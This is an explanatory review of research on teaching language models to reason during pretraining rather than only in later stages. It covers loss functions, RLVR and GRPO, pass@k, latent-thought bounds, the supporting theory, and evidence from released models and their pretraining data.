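# Training Language Models to Reason During Pretraining

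## How language models are trained and where reasoning usually enters

Language models begin with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict ordinary text from a very large corpus. Developers usually train them to work through problems step by step before answering in later, separate stages. Several research groups have proposed starting this during pretraining. Some add reasoning text to the corpus, some reward a model for thoughts that help it predict what comes next, and others build models that do extra computation internally without writing it out.

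### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model takes in and puts out text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. In English one token corresponds to about 0.8 words, as Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the token that really comes next gets more probability. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the T tokens of a text:

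$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a web page contains the question "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls; how many are left?" followed only by the answer, 15. If the model gives the token "15" a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Because the loss depends only on this probability, a model that has memorised the page can reach the same loss as one that multiplies 4 by 6 and subtracts 9, but only the model that calculates will answer correctly when the baker has 5 trays.

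### The usual sequence of stages

Pretraining applies this loss to a broad corpus, which may contain the baker's problem with a worked solution, with only the answer, or not at all. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the baker's problem, it may well produce another exercise about a baker.

Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but on a narrower range of text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between the broad corpus and the specialised stages that follow, typically built from higher-quality or instruction-formatted data. In this data, the baker's problem would appear with its steps (4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15), among many similar solutions.

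Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on chosen demonstrations, so it learns to give solutions in the format its developer wants.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies only the question and the correct answer, 15, without a demonstration. The model generates its own attempts, and a program checks the final number. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this procedure, which replaces the learned reward model used in earlier reinforcement learning on language models with a verification function. The program usually checks only the answer, so an attempt that reads "6 + 9 = 15" earns full reward even though it is based on a misreading of the problem.

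A chain of thought is the series of steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such chains without further training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Writing steps lets a model use more computation on a harder problem, and the intermediate result (24 rolls) becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Extra tokens alone did not explain the gain in accuracy, because accuracy was about the same as without a chain when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. The same happened when the model wrote the reasoning after the answer.

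### How a policy-gradient update works

In reinforcement learning the model is a "policy", a rule for choosing outputs. A policy-gradient update samples several answers from the current model, scores them, and changes the parameters so that the better answers become more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, scores each answer against the others in its group. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

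$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the baker's problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of tokens in the others, in proportion to their advantages. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, the rewards are identical and contribute nothing to the update.

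Shao and colleagues also wrote the SFT gradient in the same form, with a weight of 1 on every token of a demonstration. In this form, SFT and reinforcement learning differ in who wrote the text and how much weight each token gets. This makes it more natural to mix the two, or to apply reinforcement learning to a pretraining corpus.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of the late-stage approach. The company applied GRPO to a base model without SFT, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer, although no one had demonstrated long chains. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company added SFT and a reward for consistent language when training the full DeepSeek-R1 model.

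### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Did that training create an ability, or make an existing one more dependable? Researchers usually approach the question through pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n answers to a problem, of which c are correct, and computes

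$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. An invented example with ten samples per problem shows how the choice of k can reverse a comparison:

| | Correct on baker's problem | Correct on a harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
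| After RLVR | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 0.78 is 1 − 56/252. The RLVR model is far ahead with one try per problem but behind with five, because it now solves one problem every time but no longer solves the other.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in models trained on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 tries solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained counterpart. They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Shao and colleagues had earlier found a milder version, in which reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many answers but did not change pass@k.

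One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers, as with "6 + 9 = 15". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only when its chain of thought is also correct, and RLVR improved results on that measure at every k. Luck probably does not explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the 25 hardest grade-school questions that the base model answered correctly at least once, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

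Controlled experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model had already seen. Zhang and colleagues pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 too, even on test problems of 15 to 20 operations. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. Pass@32 fell slightly when they applied reinforcement learning after SFT, but rose when they applied it directly to the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on chess. They found that reinforcement learning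 brought out correct moves in hard puzzles that the models had almost never produced after SFT, though pretraining loss still predicted how well the models would eventually play.

These counterexamples come from small models or artificial tasks, whereas Yue and colleagues tested released models of up to 32 billion parameters. Together, the results suggest that the base model does not strictly limit what late training can achieve, but that the gains come mostly from skills already within the base model's reach.

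### Two senses of "latent thought"

The phrase "latent thought" has two meanings in this literature. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the unstated reasoning behind a piece of writing, which a model can infer and write out in words anyone can read. On the web page about the baker, the latent thought is the missing line "4 × 6 = 24, less 9", inserted before the 15.

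*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the same phrase for a vector, a list of numbers inside the network. An ordinary model turns its final vector into a token and takes that token as its next input. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model instead takes the vector itself, or a projection of it, as its next input and returns to words only after several such steps. Looped models apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token. Both are forms of hidden-state reasoning, and neither writes out its intermediate steps as text that a reader could inspect. Their appeal is that a hidden state can hold more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the capacity of a token as about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers as 40,960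 bits, though a model may use far less of that capacity.

However, the steps a model writes out don't conclusively show what it computed. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a decisive part of the computation is often present in hidden states before it appears in the text, even in models that write out their steps.

### The case for moving reasoning earlier

Written text leaves out most of the thinking that produced it. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models need so much web text. A person reading a research paper reconstructs the missing steps, but a model in ordinary pretraining has to predict the conclusion from whatever is on the page.

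The supply of text is also finite. Villalobos and colleagues projected that, if trends continued, training sets would match the usable stock of public human text in size between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Repeating text helps only for a while; *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that gains start to diminish at around four passes. Supplying the missing reasoning could ease this limit by letting a model learn more from each document. But when a stronger model writes the additions, the gain may come from that model's own knowledge. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) treats this as an open question for rewritten text in general.

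How much late training helps depends on the base model. *PRISM* (2026) tested six model families and found that mid-training added 14 to 18 points to an average over six benchmarks, and reinforcement learning added 8 to 12 more. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning left most of the models near zero on AIME. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) attributes such results to mid-training supplying missing skills, which reinforcement learning then combines. Bansal and colleagues found that 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning text during pretraining increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on competition problems, while a model four times the size did not gain more from reinforcement learning. These findings favour teaching reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. They are weaker evidence on whether that has to happen in pretraining proper, because a good mid-training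 stage might do just as well.

### The case for leaving it late

Generating thoughts takes a lot of compute. At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without SFT, sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer could at first run to 32,768 tokens, so one update could require generating up to 16.8 million tokens. Ordinary pretraining generates no tokens and gets a training signal from every token in the corpus. Placing a 100-token thought before each token of a 10-trillion-token corpus would mean generating a quadrillion tokens, and a method that compares several thoughts at each position would generate several times as many. Any workable method has to generate thoughts at only some positions, or generate them once and reuse them.

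A model early in training may also produce no useful reasoning to reward. Wei and colleagues found that models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought that lowered their accuracy. Better data and training have since lowered that threshold considerably. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and in the runs that worked, pass@1 on grade-school problems rose from about 2% to about 18%. When reinforcement learning began between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds did not improve at all. On harder problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than SFT until the extra mathematics was added to the corpus. About a fifth of the original corpus was already mathematics, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably be weaker when reinforcement learning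 began.

Teaching reasoning after pretraining also works, as DeepSeek-R1 shows, and it can use problems with checkable answers, which ordinary pretraining text lacks. The nearest substitute is to test whether a thought makes the following words easier to predict, but a thought can do that without being correct. For example, "6 + 9" helps predict "15" even when the problem calls for a different calculation.

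### What the evidence has to answer

Whether reasoning belongs in pretraining depends on three questions. The first is whether a model trained this way reasons better than one trained with the same amount of computation and equally good data in the usual order, and whether it keeps that advantage after post-training. The second is whether people can read the model's reasoning. Written thoughts must reflect what the model computes, and hidden-state reasoning requires a way to decode vectors. The third is whether designers can determine how a model reasons after reinforcement learning by selecting the thoughts it learns from.

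## Why learning to predict text could teach reasoning: the theory

The next-token loss can favour reasoning, even though it has no term for it, if the model writes a thought before it predicts. A thought that makes the real continuation more probable lowers the loss. To analyse this, researchers treat the thought as a latent (unobserved) variable on which the text depends.

### Averaging over unseen thoughts

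Let x be a piece of text and z a thought that could lie behind it. The probability of the text is an average over thoughts, in which each thought counts in proportion to how likely the model is to have it:

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)$$

In next-token prediction, x is the true next token, z is a written thought placed before it, and every probability also depends on the text so far. On the web page about the baker, x is "15" and z is anything the model might write between the question and the answer. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), introducing z is useful when predicting x directly is harder than writing z and then predicting x from it. Multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting 9 from 24 are each easier than producing 15 in one step.

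The sum covers every string the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on a lower bound instead. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of two logarithms is never above the logarithm of their average. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of thoughts:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[p_\theta(x\mid z)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\right]$$

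The right-hand side is easy to estimate by sampling some thoughts and averaging the log-probability of the true text given each one.

Suppose a model gives the true next token a probability of 0.2 without a thought, and is equally likely to write either of two thoughts. One raises the probability to 0.8, a log gain of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The other lowers it to 0.1, a log gain of −0.69. If the model writes one thought and predicts from it, its expected log gain is 0.35. The gain would be larger if it could average its predictions over both thoughts, because the token's probability would then be 0.45, a log gain of ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.81.

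Tang and colleagues express the difference of 0.46 as a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the thoughts the model writes with the thoughts that look best once the true token is known. The model writes the good thought half the time, but given the true token, that thought has probability 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.89. As noted in the proof for NVIDIA's reinforcement-pretraining method, *RLP* (2025), the gap closes when every thought gives the true token the same probability. This also happens when the model ignores its thoughts, so a tight bound doesn't show that the thinking is good.

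Averaging several thoughts before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. With two sampled thoughts, the expected gain in the example rises from 0.35 to 0.58. Bad thoughts also lower the single-thought bound sharply. If the second thought lowered the probability to 0.02 instead of 0.1, the average probability would still double, to 0.41, but the mean log gain would fall to −0.46.

The gradient of the bound has two parts. The first is a policy gradient that raises the probability of a thought according to the log-probability the model assigns to the true text after it. The second is ordinary next-token training on the true text, with the thought in the context. This second part teaches the model to use whatever thoughts it tends to write, so the thoughts and the model's way of using them can adapt to each other, and the bound does not require the thoughts to make sense to a person.

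Sampling thoughts blindly is wasteful when good ones are rare. Ruan and colleagues instead infer a thought from the finished text, using a distribution q(z | x), and then train on the thought and the text together. The matching bound is

$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)-\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p_\theta(z)}\right]$$

The last term penalizes thoughts that the model would have been unlikely to write without seeing the ending. Suppose the model copies the thought "the answer is 15" from the ending. This raises the probability of the answer to 1, but if the model had only a 5% chance of writing that thought without seeing the ending, the penalty is ln(1/0.05). The bound is then ln 0.05, the same as the answer's log-probability without a thought. A method that omits this penalty can reward copying.

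### Why a thought can help without new information

A model writes its thought from its context and parameters, so the thought adds no outside information. In classical information theory, deterministic processing cannot add information either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that this result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and argues that computation can create usable information for a limited observer. For example, the baker's question fully determines the answer, 15, but a model that gives "15" a probability of 0.05 has not worked it out.

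*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers a more specific reason. Pages about France usually name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", because it then relies only on links it has often seen.

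Prystawski and colleagues' theorem covers a chain of variables, each of which depends on the one before, and a model that sees only neighbouring pairs. An ideal learner never sees two distant variables together, so its direct prediction of one from the other is a uniform guess. Working through the variables in between gives a blend of the true probability and that guess, which is always closer to the truth. They also trained Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on ten artificial networks of 100 two-valued variables. Intermediate steps helped only when each training sample came from a local neighbourhood of the network. Models that trained on local samples and generated their own intermediate steps also needed far less data than models trained on all the variables at once.

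Web documents are local in this sense, since each covers a few related topics. The result is therefore one of the better arguments that training on ordinary text can make reasoning useful. However, it concerns how the model answers questions after next-token training, and it requires no change to pretraining.

A second reason comes from the Transformer's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it produces a token. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model receives the shuffled links of two chains and the starting point of one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can give the answer directly for chains of every length, but even a single-layer Transformer can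 solve the task if it writes down each point along the way.

### Learning when the corpus shows the steps

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) examines how much it helps to see the intermediate steps during training. It considers an unknown rule that produces the next symbol from the symbols so far, applied T times to reach an answer. The number of training examples needed does not depend on T if the examples contain the whole chain, but it can grow at almost any rate up to linear in T if they contain only the answers. Errors do accumulate over longer chains, since a step that is right 99% of the time gives a flawless chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time, but each longer chain also shows more applications of the rule.

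This theorem is about how many examples a learner needs, not how much computation it needs to find the rule. Results on gradient descent answer part of the computation question, often using parity as the example task. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so a model that looks at 49 of 50 bits can do no better than chance. The task is trivial if the model keeps a running parity, updated after each bit. For 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last one is the answer.

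In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Gradient descent needs many updates to learn this parity without intermediate steps, but only one when training supplies the correct steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of all the bits when the model writes its steps.

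In all of these settings, someone supplies the correct steps. Most web text leaves them out, so a model has to find useful steps by trying its own.

### Reinforcement learning as likelihood fitting

With the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR, the update turns out to be close to ordinary next-token training. Let p be the probability that the model answers question x correctly, and let π(z | x) be the probability that it writes attempt z. Then p is the sum of π(z | x) over the successful attempts. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

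$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\ \text{correct}}\nabla\pi(z\mid x)=\sum_{z\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)$$

The fraction π/p is the probability of an attempt given that it succeeded. Raising the log-probability of success is therefore the same as sampling attempts, keeping the correct ones, and training the model to predict them as text. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) gave an early version of this identity. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) later used it to compare training methods.

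The identity holds exactly for the logarithm of p. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, raises p itself, and its gradient lacks the factor 1/p. It fits the same successful attempts but gives less weight to problems that the model rarely solves. In the earlier example of four attempts at the baker's problem, one of them correct, REINFORCE without a baseline divides the correct attempt's gradient by four. The likelihood version divides by the number of successes, which is one. Idealised formulas give the weight that each objective puts on raising p:

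| Objective | Success rate 1% | Success rate 50% | Success rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1 |

Tajwar and colleagues also showed that the likelihood gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. REINFORCE uses only the first term. They conjecture that GRPO's large weight on nearly solved problems contributes to the fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found. When they trained base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with an approximation to the likelihood objective, pass@k rose above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons.

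Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. For a sufficiently flexible model, all these objectives have the same optimum, which is to solve every problem every time. But experiments by Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the choice of objective matters a good deal before a model reaches that optimum.

Conversely, *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites next-token training as a policy gradient in which the model guesses a token and receives a reward only if it matches the text. For this gradient to match that of ordinary next-token training, the reward must be one divided by the token's probability. A correct guess of "15" therefore receives a reward of 20 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, but only 2 if the probability was 0.5.

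*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) concludes that pretraining, mid-training, SFT and the likelihood form of reinforcement learning all apply the same loss to different data, and uses this to train on all of it together. But reinforcement learning trains on the current model's successful attempts, which change as the model does, unlike a fixed corpus.

### When demonstrations are rare

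The likelihood view helps explain why a corpus with very few worked solutions can still be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a corpus of short and long sequences. The short ones give a string of bits and then its parity, and the long ones also include intermediate steps. The central assumption is that the long sequences are correct but may be rare. In experiments with small Transformers trained from scratch, next-token prediction alone failed on unseen strings when the strings were long and the long sequences were scarce. On strings of 50 bits, models did clearly better when reinforcement learning was added afterwards.

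A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that after next-token training the model writes out the steps 10% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It is always right when it writes the steps and right half the time when it guesses, so its overall accuracy is 55%. Among its correct outputs, 18% contain the steps (0.10/0.55). Each round of training on the correct outputs and sampling again doubles the odds of writing steps, so after six rounds the model writes them 88% of the time. The outputs get longer even though the reward does not depend on length.

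If the model wrote the steps only once in a million attempts, about 20 doublings would still bring it to even odds, but a batch of a few thousand attempts would probably contain no example to learn from. Davis and Recht argue more generally that if neither the model nor its developers can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

Easy problems can substitute for rare demonstrations. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a single-layer model rewarded only for its final answers learns to follow a chain link by link, and can then handle longer chains, provided enough training examples are easy ones that start near the end of a chain. Without such examples, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

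In both results, the content of the training data is decisive. The results support including some worked reasoning or easy problems early in training. They do not show that reinforcement learning has to start during pretraining, and the parity experiments follow the usual order, with all next-token prediction done before reinforcement learning.

### Does a helpful thought have to be reasoning?

A thought can make "15" easier to predict without being correct, as "6 + 9" did. The table below uses invented figures to compare "6 + 9" with three other thoughts. Without a thought, "15" has a probability of 0.05. The last column gives the answer each thought would lead to if the baker had 5 trays, in which case the correct answer would be 21.

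| Thought | Probability of "15" | Log gain | Answer with 5 trays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "School arithmetic; expect a small whole number" | 0.10 | 0.69 | No particular number |
| "I know this exercise; the answer is 15" | 0.90 | 2.89 | 15 |
| "6 + 9" | 0.90 | 2.89 | 15 |
| "4 × 6 = 24, less 9" | 0.90 | 2.89 | 21 |

All four thoughts earn a positive reward. The first restates the topic and guesses the format, which helps a little on many pages. The second recalls a fact, and the third gets the right number from the wrong operation. On this page, both earn at least as much as the fourth, the calculation. Their rewards would reveal the difference only if the question changed, and ordinary text rarely contains the same problem twice with different numbers. Over a large and varied corpus, the calculation should earn more on average because it keeps working on new problems. The size of its advantage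 depends on how much of the corpus requires calculation and how much a model can predict from topic, format and memory.

Recalling a fact can also be part of reasoning. "The capital of France is Paris" is a remembered fact, but in the example from Prystawski and colleagues it is the step that connects the question to the answer. Whether a thought counts as reasoning depends on how the model uses it, so reasoning can't be identified from its wording alone.

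Rewarding correct answers doesn't determine how a model reaches them, even on well-defined problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed a model that solves their chain task almost perfectly by wandering, mostly backwards, until it happens to reach the right end. They also proved that training finds the direct route, but their proof applies to a simplified model and task, and there is no such guarantee for thoughts about web pages.

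Experiments with deliberately bad steps show that a reasoning trace can be useful without being sound. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports on models trained to write a reasoning trace before solving a planning problem. As more of the training traces were swapped between problems, accuracy fell and then recovered to match or exceed that of the model trained on unswapped traces, even though the traces the models wrote became less valid. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces. Both experiments used supervised traces on narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence about how often thoughts learned from ordinary text would be empty.

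### What the theorems leave out

The corpora in these proofs are much cleaner than web text. Their demonstrations of parity are always correct, and each problem has one answer. Ordinary text contains mistakes, and a model cannot predict many of its tokens, such as the name of a character in a story, however long it thinks. Ordinary text also shows only one of the many reasonable ways to continue a passage, so a thought that leads to a good paraphrase of the next sentence may receive a lower reward than one that happens to suggest the exact words.

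The learners are also idealised. Prystawski and colleagues assume a learner that finds the best possible distribution, Hanneke and colleagues place no limit on computation, and Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse a linear model with a single layer. A large Transformer trained on everything at once may settle on easy thoughts first and then improve little, or it may learn in ways that none of these theoretical models allow. We can't use Jensen's bound to predict which will happen, because it holds whether the thoughts are good or bad.

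These theorems also don't account for how much computation the learning takes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs, on average, a thousand attempts for each success it can learn from. A developer could use the same computation to train on more text or to train a larger model, and the theorems don't establish which use is better.

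## What released models show about reasoning acquired in ordinary pretraining

The theorems leave open whether a large model picks up any reasoning from ordinary text. Researchers have looked for signs of it in existing models. Some run tests on copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and others try to identify the documents that led a model to answer as it does.

### Correcting planted errors

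In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested whether models can recover from a mistake in their reasoning. The researchers gave a model a question and a chain of thought containing an error, then had it continue the text. For the baker's problem, such a chain might read "4 × 6 = 26, less 9 leaves 17". The model will answer 17 unless it rechecks the multiplication, in which case it can still reach the correct answer, 15.

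Essential AI called this situational reflection when the flawed chain came from another source, and self-reflection when it was the model's own earlier attempt. The researchers counted correct final answers and also had a language model judge whether the continuation pointed out the error.

The tests used checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The ability to recover from errors appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. After 4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model corrected at least some errors on all six self-reflection tasks. Ending the flawed chain of reasoning with "Wait," made models more likely to point out the mistake.

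These checkpoints had no reinforcement learning, so they support the view that late training often makes an existing behavior more frequent. But a model that recovers from an error it is given may rarely check its work otherwise. It may also reach the right answer by ignoring the flawed reasoning and solving the problem from scratch, so explicit mentions of the error are better evidence of reflection than accuracy is. Since the training data did not vary, the study can't show which text the models learned this from.

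### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the relevant text in the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the log-probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model for every document. The estimate compares two gradients instead:

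$$I(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$$

Here x is the document, y is the model's answer to a question, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The influence is positive when training on the document would change the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely. H is too large to compute for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it.

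Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across pretraining by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, which were simple, the models wrote out their steps to calculate expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line through two points, or solve a linear equation. The researchers chose types of question that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

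If a model answers by recalling solutions it has seen, documents containing those solutions should rank among the most influential. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that gave the result of an intermediate step but ranked below the top 500.

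The documents that ranked high for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Some of this overlap came from how the steps were formatted, but the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar and required no reasoning. It was also mostly absent between different types of reasoning question. The models therefore seem to have learned separate, reusable procedures from ordinary documents, and the study offers less support for a general reasoning skill.

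The sample was a small part of the corpus, so it could have missed rare documents containing exact solutions. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, which seems right. A bigger concern is that the analysis covered only pretraining data, while the answers came from models that had been through SFT, which could have taught them to write out steps. The analysis also treated the attention layers as fixed, although some reasoning may take place there.

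The method passed one causal test. When the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. Running this test on pretraining data would have required training the whole model again.

Two later studies use related methods but don't settle the question. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to SFT data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examines moral reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using a tool that searches the training data for phrases in the model's responses. For English responses, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from mid-training and 2.8% from post-training. However, pretraining supplies most of the text, so most matches would come from it even by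 chance. A shared phrase also doesn't show that a document caused the response.

### What developers now add before post-training

Recent open models have learned from much more than ordinary web text by the time post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, describes a 100-billion-token mid-training mix that includes about 8.3 billion tokens of thinking traces (long written chains of thought) from nine sources. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote many of these traces. One new dataset trains particular reasoning habits through tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem. The developers chose these habits partly because earlier work had linked their presence in base models to better results from reinforcement learning.

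NVIDIA adds such material earlier and in larger amounts. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) already included "SFT-style" data in the pretraining mix, meaning questions with worked answers and similar demonstrations. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, including 4.3 million new scientific reasoning examples totaling about 31.7 billion tokens. NVIDIA selected advanced scientific documents and gave all or part of each one to a large reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model wrote a difficult question inspired by the text, then answered it without seeing the text again. Each training example combines the question, reasoning trace and answer. The pretraining mix also contains mathematics and code answers written by DeepSeek-R1.

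*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding shares for Nemotron 3 Nano and its own model, Soofi S, which reuses much of NVIDIA's data. Multiplying those shares by the length of each phase gives the approximate amounts below. The Olmo 3 figure is a sum of the token counts in its report.

| Model | Stage | Material | Tokens | Share of stage |
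|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Thinking traces | 8.3 billion | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining, first phase | SFT-style | 3.4 trillion | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining, second phase | SFT-style | 0.44 trillion | 29% |
| Soofi S | Pretraining, first phase | Reasoning and SFT-style | 2.8 trillion | 14% |
| Soofi S | Pretraining, second phase | Reasoning and SFT-style | 1.3 trillion | 20% |

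The rows are not directly comparable because SFT-style data includes short answers and general instructions as well as long reasoning, and developers often repeat it. The first-phase mix for Soofi S, for example, includes five copies of a 271-billion-token pool of specialised synthetic text. Even so, these models were trained on trillions of tokens of demonstration-style text before post-training.

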